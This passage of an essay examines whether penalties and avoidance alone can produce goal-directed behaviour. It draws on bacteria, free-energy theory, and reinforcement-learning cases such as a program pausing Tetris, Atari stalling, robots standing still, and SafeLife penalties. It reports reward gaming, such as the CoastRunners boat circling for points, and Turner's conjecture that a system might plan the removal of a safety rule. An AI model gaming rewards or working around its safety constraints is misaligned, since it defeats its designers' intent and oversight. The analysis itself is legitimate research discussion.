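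A system with only the "going badly" signal could do more than Ocean's argument suggests. Imagine a bacterium moving along a line in equal steps, with food most concentrated at one point. It receives the signal when a step takes it to a lower concentration, and then chooses left or right at random. Otherwise it continues in the same direction. It therefore keeps going while it is climbing towards the food, and once it passes the peak, it takes two downhill steps on average before it turns back. This cycle repeats, so the bacterium spends nearly all its time close to the food.

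The bacterium will also follow the food if we move it, and will find it from either side. It responds only to deterioration and need not contain anything that represents food or a destination, though an observer might conclude that it has the positive goal of reaching the food. As with the 20 choices, the signal contains a direction because it depends on whether things have become worse.

The result is different if the signal indicates only that the present place is harmful. The bacterium will tumble until it leaves the harmful patch, then swim off in whatever direction it was facing. If almost the whole world is harmful, it will keep tumbling until it happens to reach the one safe place, and then swim out the other side. It will stay there only if its default is to stop when nothing is wrong. A system with this default will stop in the first harmless place it finds, and the default explains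 this as much as the aversion does.

In Byrnes's account, positive valence also keeps a sequence going, such as the lines of a song. A system without it could still complete a long sequence if carrying on were its default, but nothing would strengthen the sequence while it was going well. Byrnes also observed that people find it easier to work out how something might happen when they want it to happen than when they want it not to. A person who keeps discarding unpleasant thoughts will have trouble examining a possible disaster in detail.

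However, positive valence is not the same as a positive goal. Byrnes describes someone cold who goes upstairs for a sweater. Walking upstairs isn't pleasant, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence, so the person acts on it. Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that we do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. By this definition, even Ayars's professor, who does everything out of fear, has positive valence for each task she does. Positive valence explains how an aversion can lead to a definite plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan serves anything other than avoidance.

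The biology is also less settled than the comparison with bacteria suggests. Byrnes guesses that human valence descends from a similar signal in worm-like ancestors about 600 million years ago. A commenter who had studied dopamine for years said the theory fit a lot of research, but that there was not yet enough evidence to establish that dopamine signals valence. The tiny present-day worm *C. elegans* runs and tumbles, but it also gradually bends its path towards a favourable direction.

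### Why prohibitions might stay simple

A signal that works from moment to moment may not produce plans that begin long before the outcome. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner argues that positive values can lead to such plans but prohibitions usually can't. He uses "shard" to mean a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

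Turner's example is a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later she is near some juice but facing away. She happens to turn, sees the juice and drinks it, so she learns to turn towards nearby juice. Another time she is further away and wanders until she is close enough for the earlier habits to take over, so she learns to go to where the juice is. Each new habit leads to a situation in which an older one works. Eventually, he suggests, the baby learns to plan, and her plans can take account of juice, friends and other things she values.

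Suppose designers penalise an AI system for killing people, and it learns "if going to kill people, then don't". Obeying this rule avoids a penalty, which may strengthen the rule a little, but it doesn't lead to another situation where the rule applies. Turner therefore expects the rule to stay "stubby" while other shards become more sophisticated and lead the system around it. They might even lead the system to plan the rule's removal, provided it doesn't notice that the plan would lead to killing. He recommends teaching systems to protect and help people instead. He presents the argument as a guess based on intuitions he does not spell out.

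The mathematics of returns supports part of this claim. Suppose juice gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best return is 1 from one step away, 0.9 from two steps away and about 0.39 from ten steps away. Each step towards the juice improves the return, so training can teach the baby to approach from further and further away. Now suppose killing gives −1 and the system can always do something else without penalty. The best return is then 0 from every situation, including the last moment before it would have killed someone, so the system gains nothing by acting earlier.

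When avoidance is unreliable, it can also influence choices made well before the danger. If a robot walking beside a cliff has a 5 per cent chance of falling at each step, and a fall gives a reward of −1, each step along the edge carries an expected penalty of 0.05. The robot then has a reason to take another path, and perhaps to choose differently even earlier. The same is true early in training, when a system still makes many mistakes. The aversion can spread back to earlier choices until the system avoids the danger so reliably that it has little left to learn.

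A commenter on Turner's post generalised this point, arguing that learning depends on how much the outcome varies with the system's choices. If the baby's choices decide whether she gets juice, and she gets it with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when she succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when she succeeds 1 or 99 per cent of the time. Most people can easily avoid killing anyone, so that outcome hardly varies. But a baby who always carried a juice dispenser would also have nothing to learn, because she would always get juice, and nor would a baby in a desert without juice, because she never would. On this view, positive values and prohibitions usually differ in how much their outcomes vary, but the difference can reverse.

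Another commenter compared juice with mouldy food, which may take several steps to avoid, such as throwing out the old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. The commenter suggested that positive values usually pick out a small set of situations, while prohibitions leave a large set open. If people were very easy to kill by accident, situations in which nobody died would be rare, and a rule against killing might require elaborate plans.

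One writer in the thread agreed that the rule would then become more sophisticated but argued that a difference remained. The desire for juice leads the baby into situations where that desire can act again and be strengthened. A rule against killing may apply many times, but only because the world contains many opportunities to kill. The writer admitted they could not say exactly what the remaining difference was. The cliff example suggests that it may be small, because a robot that learns to avoid the edge can also learn to avoid the path leading to it.

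Some commenters thought the wording of the value might matter. One proposed that "not wanting to kill" filters out plans the system has already made, while "wanting to not kill" generates plans. Another pointed out that the two phrases usually mean the same thing in ordinary English. The distinction between filtering and generating plans is still useful, because filtering can't explain where the remaining plans come from. In a system that only avoids, they must come from habits, chance or the prior.

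There was also disagreement about why it matters whether rewards are above or below zero. One commenter argued that a system has a reason to seek out a choice between two actions if at least one is worth more than zero, and to avoid it if both are worth less. If staying away gives 0, a choice between rewards of 2 and 1 is worth seeking and a choice between −1 and −2 is worth avoiding, even though the rewards differ by 1 in both cases. Someone replied that this describes the best policy, and that learned policies may differ for another reason. Rewarding a baby for approaching juice strengthens the approach, which may then carry over to new situations. Penalising her for it weakens the approach but doesn't determine what she will do instead.

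Turner's argument therefore gives us a reason to expect long, organised plans more often from positive values than from avoidance. But a system that only avoids danger might also make such plans if the danger is hard to escape. In that case, we should expect it to stop making them once we provide an easy and permanent escape.

### The dark room

Some neuroscientists explain all behaviour as a kind of avoidance. The free-energy principle, developed by Karl Friston, holds that organisms act to minimise surprise, which here means the improbability of what they sense. One objection is that an animal could do this by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark) debate this objection in conversation.

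Friston's answer is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. If its model m gives a sensation s the probability p(s | m), the surprise is

−log₂ p(s | m)

in bits. The variety of the sensations themselves, H(s), is lowest in the dark room. But the animal minimises its average surprise relative to its model, which Friston writes as H(s | m), and this can be high in the same room.

Suppose an animal expects darkness 1 per cent of the time and divides the other 99 per cent equally among 16 bright scenes. In a dark room nothing changes, so H(s) is 0, but each moment of darkness carries a surprise of about 6.6 bits. Outside, where the 16 scenes follow one another at random, H(s) is 4 bits and each scene carries a surprise of about 4 bits, so the animal reduces its surprise by leaving the room. An animal that had evolved to live in caves would have different expectations and would stay.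 Friston and colleagues point out that such animals exist.

This answer works only if the animal can't learn to expect darkness. After enough time in the room, a flexible learner might revise its model and no longer find the room surprising. Some expectations must therefore resist revision, at least within the animal's lifetime. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives innate aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of prior beliefs that define what is surprising. These could drive a hungry animal out of the room, although they don't indicate where to find food.

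*Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* proposes that agents "expect to explore and would be surprised if they did not". This expectation seems to be a positive goal described in different terms. We can turn any list of rewards for a finite set of outcomes into expectations. If the model gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2ʳ, where r is its reward, the surprise of an outcome equals a constant minus r. Minimising surprise then selects the same outcome as maximising reward.

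Whether an expectation amounts to a positive goal depends on how it spreads probability over outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. A model that gives starvation a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally assigns starvation a surprise of about 20 bits and every other outcome about 10. An animal with this model avoids starvation and is indifferent to everything else. A model that gives one outcome a probability of 90 per cent and divides the rest equally assigns that outcome a surprise of about 0.15 bits and every other outcome about 13. An animal with this model works towards that outcome, just as if it had a positive goal. Both animals minimise surprise, so knowing that an animal does so isn't enough to tell whether avoidance or a positive goal explains its behaviour.

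Thornton makes a similar objection with four imaginary camera robots at a football ground. All four minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first tries to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier. The second finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. The third avoids areas without texture and explores the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Since all four have the same instruction to reduce surprise, the differences in their behaviour come from their models.

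Friston replies that the choice of model is not arbitrary, because evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark doubts that this is enough, since many animals share a woodland and each is adapted to it in its own way. He accepts that the dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, but says we still have to explain how we came to be such creatures. *The Problems with Prediction* raises a similar dark-room problem, which is to explain what environment an organism's actions lead it to occupy, if not the dark room.

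The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has concluded from the dark room that perception and action must involve more than reducing surprise. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that his objection doesn't apply to the theory, because surprise is always relative to a particular model. This reply defends the theory by letting the model contain whatever gives the behaviour its direction. If an animal leaves a dark room, we can always say that it expected to explore. That explains the behaviour only if we have separate evidence of the expectation, for example that the animal also leaves a bright room where nothing ever changes.

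## Programs that pause, stall or stand still

One program paused Tetris just before losing, although nobody penalised it for losing and all its objectives were values that it tried to increase. The pause looks like avoidance because nothing gets worse in a paused game, just as in a dark room. Other programs have stalled after training with penalties, and some have stalled while collecting positive rewards. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the designer rewarded and penalised, which null action the program had, and whether it could have done better by acting.

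### How a program came to pause Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but Murphy states that the work is real. The program ran each game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can return to an earlier moment. It read only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, which store values such as the player's score and position, and did not use the picture or sound.

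Murphy assumed that some of these values always go up when a player is winning. He recorded himself playing each game briefly, and his software searched the recording for values that rose. A single value can fall even as the player advances. The level number, for example, drops from 4 to 1 when Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1. So the software looked for ordered lists of values and compared them the way a dictionary orders words, with the level number counting only when the world numbers are equal. Each list that never went down during some sample of the recording became an objective. Objectives that rose more over the whole recording got more weight, and those that ended lower than they began got none.

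To play, the program kept 40 possible futures, which were sequences of button presses lasting about 1 to 13 seconds. It built them mainly from fragments of Murphy's own play. It took the first sixth of a second of each future as a possible next move, tried each move followed by each of the 40 futures, and checked which objectives had gone up by the end. It then made the move with the best score and repeated the process.

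In an early version of Murphy's program, a coming loss counted directly against a move, because the program tried several random continuations and included the worst result in the move's score. Murphy abandoned this rule because a player who knows a good continuation doesn't have to follow a bad one. In the final version, a move's score came from the futures in which objectives went up, and it could not be negative. A coming loss was not subtracted from this score and only removed gains that the move might otherwise have led to.

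The program kept or replaced futures based on a separate score, which could be negative. If a future tended to lower the objectives whatever move came before it, the program was likely to replace it. Losing could count against a future only if it lowered the values in memory, and losing a life often barely changed them. Mario once jumped into an easy pit at the start of World 1-3. Murphy thinks this was the best future the program had found, because dying set Mario back by only one screen and the objectives did not include the number of lives. In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted lives until it reached the last one.

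On that last life, the program paused Bubble Bobble for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until it found a good future. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy writes that paused states "probably look like modest progress", because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising.

Murphy does not say so, but the same explanation probably applies to Tetris. Some objectives his software learned for the game appeared to be frame counters, which rose steadily throughout the recording. He also found that waiting usually improved some objectives, so sometimes all 40 futures consisted of pressing nothing. Suppose the program has only two objectives, the score with a weight of 3 and a frame counter with a weight of 1. A future in which play continues raises both and contributes 4. A future in which the game ends and the memory resets raises neither and contributes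 0. If the counter keeps running during a pause, a paused future contributes 1, so the program will pause once every way of playing on leads to the end of the game.

If the program chose whatever raised its objectives most, that would explain both the pause and its play beforehand. An aversion to losing does not explain the earlier play, in which the program stacked its pieces badly and completed no rows. Murphy suggests that it dropped pieces as soon as possible because each one earned a few points.

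Avoidance is therefore probably the wrong description of the paused Tetris game, although the program did avoid losing. We could check by removing the frame counters from the objectives and running the program again. If it still paused, something other than the counters would have to explain the pause.

### Atari games in which doing nothing scores zero

Programs trained by reinforcement learning have faced a similar choice in games for the Atari 2600 console. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced software that lets a program play these games and usually uses the change in score as the reward. They trained five versions of a learning program on 55 games and compared them with simple programs that did not learn. In Tennis, Double Dunk (a basketball game) and Journey Escape, a program that did nothing beat all five.

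| Average score | Tennis | Double Dunk | Journey Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −24.0 | −15.6 | −18,202 |
| The five learners, worst to best | −0.2 to −0.1 | −23.2 to −13.1 | −14,731 to −8,441 |
| One fixed action, with 5 per cent random actions | −0.3 | −20.3 | −10,694 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching ahead in the emulator | 2.8 | 24.0 | 7,683 |

Bellemare and colleagues point out that a Tennis player has to do something fairly elaborate to win a point, but can avoid losing points by simple means. One is to refuse to serve, which a program could do for ever, so they needed a time limit. The learners' scores of almost exactly zero suggest that they had found some such method, but don't prove it, since a program that won as many points as it lost would also average zero.

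In Double Dunk the learners had the same null action and faced heavy penalties, yet they didn't stall, and four of the five scored worse than random play. Their exploration during training may explain this. They chose a random action 5 per cent of the time, or about 180 times in a five-minute game. The third row of the table shows that a program that otherwise repeats a single action loses almost nothing this way in Tennis but about 20 points in Double Dunk, presumably because a few random actions are enough to start the game. A learner that almost always did nothing would still have received heavy penalties, so it had little chance to discover that complete inaction scores 0.

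Penalties therefore produce stalling only if the program has a null action that reliably protects it while it is still learning.

The last row shows that doing nothing was not the best policy in any of the three games. The program in that row tried many sequences of actions in the emulator before each move. Another program, which searched only about a third of a second ahead, scored −23.8 in Tennis, hardly better than random play. By the time it could detect a lost point, it was probably too late to reach the ball.

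In the adventure game Pitfall, learning programs stalled even though large positive scores were possible. The game has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that standard learning programs scored zero or less. Some learned to stand still and others to move back and forth near the start. We would expect avoidance to produce this variety, because an aversion to losing points does not favour one harmless behaviour over another.

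The programs may have stalled because they received many penalties before any reward. If each trip into the rooms carries a 10-point penalty and a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a treasure worth 20,000 points, a trip gains 10 points on average, so the best policy is to keep exploring. But about 95 per cent of programs that make 50 trips will find no treasure and will learn only that trips lose points.

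Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this problem with Go-Explore, a program that kept an archive of the places it had reached. It repeatedly returned to one of them and explored from there, so a few lost points did not drive it back to the start. Given the player's position and room, it averaged 59,494 points in Pitfall, where the maximum is about 112,000. The team later reported in *First return, then explore* (2020) that Go-Explore beat the previous best results on every hard-to-explore Atari game except one, in which both it and earlier programs reached the maximum score.

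The earlier programs were therefore inactive because they had failed to find anything better to do. Adding a reward for novelty had not been enough to prevent this, since programs with one had also failed to score above zero in Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that these programs lost track of promising places or could not get back to them.

A program can also learn from penalties to avoid things without stalling. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes programs trained from various points in games people had played. In Private Eye, where some objects take away points, the program learned to dodge them, even when they moved fast and unpredictably, and still collected most of the rewards nearby. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player who touches a monster loses a life but no points, the program did not learn to avoid monsters.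 The two games differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the learned avoidance came from the penalties and not from a general tendency to stay alive.

### Stalls with other causes

A program can also fail to serve because it hasn't worked out that it needs to. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on Atari games. After a player loses the ball in Breakout, the screen may show no ball until the player presses a button to serve the next one. If the model doesn't infer this from the image, the game stalls. To an observer, this would look the same as a Tennis program avoiding the loss of points by not serving.

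The benchmark can also send the model a message that it has lost a life and a new one has begun. If the model then serves, it probably hadn't understood the situation before, since a model that was stalling to avoid losing would have no reason to serve after reading the message. The benchmark replaces any invalid answer with a null action, so some of the inactivity may instead come from badly formatted answers.

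Designers sometimes prevent stalling by penalising it. *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020) extended the Atari software to games with several players. In Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers, one player could hold up the game forever by not acting, so the designers made a player lose after stalling for several hundred frames. Under this rule, doing nothing leads to a loss, so even a program that only avoids penalties has to play.

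A program can also stall without a null action. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes a program that often reached the 750-step limit in simulated tennis matches without finishing them. It kept returning the ball defensively and took no risks. The researchers concluded that the penalties for long rallies were too small and that defensive play was the best policy under their rewards. This program had apparently learned what the rewards favoured, unlike the programs that stood still in Pitfall.

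They then penalised unfinished matches, increased the penalty for each step, rewarded attempts to win points and changed the probabilities that governed rallies. They also gave the win to whoever was ahead at the time limit. Because they made all these changes at once, we can't tell which mattered most, or whether the penalty for unfinished matches would have been enough on its own.

### Robots that stand still

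Engineers who train walking robots usually reward them for moving as commanded and penalise them for wasting energy or moving jerkily. A robot can avoid most of these penalties by standing still.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation. At each step, it received a reward of 20 times its forward speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 7 at 0.35 metres per second. Nine other terms penalised such things as sideways movement, mechanical work, hard footfalls and slipping feet. With all these terms at full strength, the robot learned to stay in place, which the researchers attribute to the penalties on joint movement. They solved the problem by starting with very small penalties and gradually increasing them.

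Some invented figures show why the order could matter. Suppose an untrained robot thrashes around, earning 1 point for forward speed and losing 4 in penalties, for a total of −3. Standing still scores about 0, so the robot improves its score by moving less. Skilled walking might earn 7 and lose 3, for a total of 4, but the robot would have to try many clumsy gaits before it could walk that well. If the penalties start at a tenth of their strength, thrashing scores 0.6, which is better than standing still. The robot can then learn to walk, and refine its walking as the penalties grow.

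The method comes from *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), which multiplies the penalties by a factor that rises towards 1 during training. The factor does not apply to terms that measure the task, so the robot learns the task first and the constraints later. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar schedule for the same reason. Without the schedule, the robot may neglect the reward for following the commanded speed and stand still, because standing still keeps several penalties low at once.

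With this method, the penalties are at or near full strength by the end of training, and the robot still walks. So two robots could finish training under the same rewards, one walking and the other standing still, because they encountered the penalties in a different order.

Avoidance is a reasonable description of what training favoured in the robot that stood still, but the robot need not contain an aversion, just as the table of board patterns contained none.

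Kumar and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison. They describe the robot's behaviour with full penalties from the start and with gradually increasing ones, but they also gradually increased other difficulties, such as changes in the robot's mass and in friction. Most reports of stalling are weaker evidence. Engineers tend to mention a stall in a sentence or two when explaining how they fixed it, and seldom describe a second run that differed only in the penalty. Programs that didn't stall under similar penalties would not need a fix, so we rarely hear about them. These reports show that stalling happens, but not how often or how large a penalty it takes.

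*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that received a positive reward at the end of each episode for reaching a target. It also received penalties throughout the episode, which were larger while it walked. The robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run to the target.

Discounting makes later penalties count for less, which may explain why it ran late and not early. The researchers corrected the behaviour with a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

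An observer who watched only the first few seconds might have concluded that this robot was only avoiding the penalty for moving. The penalty explains why the robot waited, but not why it then ran to the target. By starting the robot in different places, the observer could have seen it reach the target by different routes, which would be evidence of a positive goal.

### Stalls that earn positive rewards

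Sometimes a program learns to stand still because its designers have accidentally rewarded it for doing so. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a competition on controlling a simulated human skeleton. One team found that its programs ended up standing still, and blamed a very low penalty for not moving. Moving at the correct speed earned 10 points, and the team multiplied the penalty by 8, up to a maximum of 12, so that standing still would bring a small net loss of points.

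These figures suggest that standing still had previously earned a good deal. Eight times the original penalty would exceed 10 if the original was more than 1.25, and a penalty of 1.25 would have left a motionless skeleton with 8.75 of the 10 points. So although the team's remedy was a larger penalty, the programs had probably been standing still to get an easy positive reward rather than to escape a negative one.

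*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a similar risk. The designers rewarded a four-legged robot for placing its feet on targets and keeping them there until it hit the next ones. Other terms favoured smooth movement and feet that didn't slip. A robot that never moved could get the most from every term except the reward for reaching new targets. The designers therefore added a positive reward for starting the phase of a step in which the foot swings forward, whereas other teams had penalised standing still.

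A program can also fail to finish a task while staying active. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It never needed to finish the race, and although its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

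*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that programs can also loop through small rewards in some Atari games, and that this can produce the highest score even though the program ignores what people would consider the main goal. As in CoastRunners, the rewards are enough to explain the loop without any penalty.

The boat's high score makes it much more likely that the program was circling for points than that it was averse to ending the race, though either would explain why the boat never crossed the finish line. Moving the targets beyond the line would test this. A program that circles for points should follow the targets across, while one averse to finishing should stay behind the line.

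## Training experiments that use penalties alone or vary their size

Researchers can measure how much of a program's behaviour a penalty causes by adding the penalty, changing its size or training the program with the penalty alone. In experiments with robots, grid worlds and language models, the effect of a penalty has depended largely on whether the program had an easy way to escape it and on what the program already tended to do.

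### A robot that learns from collisions

Prescott and Mayhew, in *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* (1991), trained a simulated robot to drive around a room five metres square without hitting anything. The robot could sense the distance to the nearest obstacle in three directions and received a penalty for each collision.

Prescott and Mayhew recognised that with this penalty alone, the robot would do best to stay still or drive in a small, safe circle, so they added feedback that encouraged it to keep to a certain speed. They also started it with a policy of driving forwards in every situation, and set its initial estimates of the return to the highest it could earn, so that it would not settle too soon for a mediocre policy.

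After 50,000 training steps, the average distance between collisions had risen from about 0.9 metres to 47.4 metres over ten runs, and the average speed had more than doubled. The robot braked and reversed when an obstacle was very close, but turned sharply without slowing down when it had more room. If it started too close to an obstacle to turn away, it could stop, back off, turn and drive on. It did nearly as well in a room it had not been trained in.

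The penalty explains why the robot steered away from walls, but not why it was driving. Either the speed feedback or the initial habit of driving forwards could explain that. Training a second robot with the same habit but no speed feedback would have distinguished between these explanations. If the second robot had gradually slowed to a halt, that would have shown that the habit alone was not enough.

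### Punishing a robot arm

Adding a penalty to a task that already has a reward can slow learning without causing a stall. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, in *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning* (2017), trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach a target in at most ten moves. Every version received a reward for bringing its hand within 10 millimetres of the target. Some also received a penalty when a joint neared the end of its range, where a real arm might be damaged.

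The researchers tried four penalties. One applied only at the very end of the joint's range, and the other three grew in different ways as the joint approached it. They tuned the learning settings separately for each penalty.

| Feedback | Average error after training | Error added up over training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 39 mm | 1.17 m |
| Reward, and a penalty only at the limit | 36 mm | 1.43 m |
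| Reward, and a penalty that grows in a straight line | 33 mm | 1.35 m |
| Reward, and an abrupt exponential penalty | 36 mm | 1.69 m |
| Reward, and a smooth exponential penalty | 24 mm | 1.99 m |

All four penalties slowed learning. The arms with penalties ended slightly closer to the target on average than the arm with only a reward, but the differences were not statistically significant. None of the arms stopped doing the task, presumably because keeping still would have avoided the penalties but also missed the reward.

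Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the arm the same information about its joints as a sensory input, without a penalty. With either exponential version of this signal, the arm learned slightly faster than with the reward alone. Information that a joint was near its limit therefore helped the arm learn, but penalising it for this during training did not.

The learning method reflects the argument that avoidance lacks a direction. In the program, a critic predicts the return and an actor chooses the movement. The actor changes only when a result is better than the critic predicted, because moving away from a bad action doesn't guarantee finding a better one.

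A penalty can still teach the actor to avoid something. Suppose the critic has learned to predict −0.5 near a joint's limit. If the arm happens to turn away and receives 0, the result is 0.5 better than predicted. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat that movement, which is how the arm learns to avoid the limit.

### Raising the penalty for side effects

A program that can escape a penalty by doing nothing should stop acting if the penalty is large enough. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested this in a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine which cells live and die at each step. A program earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area and 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes. Green patterns nearby earn nothing, but a careless program will destroy them.

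In some runs, Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted λ from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state, and gave it back if the program restored the cell. In levels where nothing changed by itself, λ = 1 gave a reasonable compromise, although the programs still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, the programs tended to do nothing and never completed their tasks.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* compares penalty sizes more finely, using levels with randomly changing patterns. When the task was to remove cells, the size of the penalty made little difference as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, the programs' rewards dropped quickly, and their side effects then fell to nearly zero. No intermediate penalty produced a program that was both careful and effective.

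The change might be abrupt because removing a red cell stops being worthwhile once λ passes a threshold. Suppose removal earns 1 point and disturbs three other cells. The program gains 1 − 3λ, so removal is worthwhile only when λ is below one third. A gentler technique that disturbed only one other cell would remain worthwhile until λ reached 1. The abrupt change suggests that the programs had not found such a technique and could cause less damage only if they stopped removing red cells.

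When the task was to create patterns, every program did worse than one that took no action. The combined score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects

A program that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. One that earns half the possible reward in 500 steps gets 50 points before the deduction for side effects, so it scores below 0 if its side effects exceed 0.25. Every trained program had a negative score, whatever its penalty.

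A program can incur the penalty even if it does nothing, because some levels contain "spawners", which keep creating living cells at random and so move the grid away from its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley found that in an otherwise empty region of spawners, a program with the penalty would destroy the spawners to stop them creating new patterns. The penalty therefore made programs more destructive towards the random patterns than they were without it.

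We should expect this from avoidance when standing still brings penalties. But only the grid's starting arrangement is free of penalties, so avoiding penalties here is the same as restoring that arrangement.

Programs without the side-effect penalty could also get stuck. In SafeLife, a program loses the points for a pattern if the pattern collapses. It can prevent this by standing beside the pattern, because the cells around the program freeze. When the discount rate γ was low, programs often stayed there to avoid an immediate loss and missed later gains.

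For example, suppose a program loses 3 points now if it leaves a pattern, but can then earn 6 points 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later points are worth only 0.73 now, so staying is better. With γ = 0.97, they are worth about 3.26, so leaving is better. Wainwright and Eckersley chose γ = 0.97 partly to reduce this problem. An observer might think a program with γ = 0.9 is more averse to losses than one with γ = 0.97, although they differ only in how much they discount the future.

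### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

A program can learn to avoid failure without receiving any penalties. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that learn by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and training turns this estimate into a reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive and another, log D, is always negative, but both give a higher reward to moves that look more like the expert's.

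Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and gives D = 0.5 for every move. With logarithms to base 10, each step earns about 0.3 under the first formula and −0.3 under the second. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls. With γ = 0.99, its return under the first formula is 2.9 if it falls after 10 steps and about 30 if it stays up for 1,000. Under the second formula the returns are −2.9 and about −30, so falling early gives the higher return.

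Kostrikov and colleagues ran the positive version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The discriminator was untrained and always gave 0.5, so the rewards contained no information about the expert. The robot still scored around 1,000 points per episode, about a third of the expert's score and more than a program trained to copy the expert's moves directly. It received the same positive reward for every step, and falling only stopped the rewards, although an observer might have thought the robot was averse to falling.

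Always-positive rewards caused trouble when the program had to finish quickly, because it could earn more by delaying. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, moving from 2 to the goal earns about 0.477, and going back from 2 to 1 earns almost nothing. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the direct route has a return of about 0.77, while going back once before finishing gives about 1.06. If the rewards stayed the same, going back and forth forever would give about 15.

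The same problem occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. When the rewards were always positive, the arm completely failed to learn the behaviour, despite having 600 human demonstrations.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. Most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes the program's actions from the expert's. Programs trained with this formula often ended episodes early to avoid further penalties and did not learn to imitate the expert.

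Kostrikov and colleagues corrected these biases by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. Reaching this state becomes valuable when the expert finishes quickly, but not when the expert keeps going. Earlier methods had implicitly given the end state a reward of 0, which determined in advance whether ending was attractive.

### Language models trained only on their mistakes

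Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether avoiding errors is enough to improve a language model. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. At each stage, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. One version learned only from penalties for its incorrect answers, and another only from rewards for its correct ones. Two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, used both.

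The researchers measured Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 is the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from MATH that were not used in training and on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 | AMC, Pass@1 | AMC, Pass@256 |
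|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their size | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

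Training with penalties alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH by 12.5 percentage points, nearly as much as PPO or GRPO did. With 256 attempts per problem, the model still solved as many problems as the base model. The model trained only with rewards gained almost as much accuracy but solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. On MATH, it fell behind the base model with as few as four attempts.

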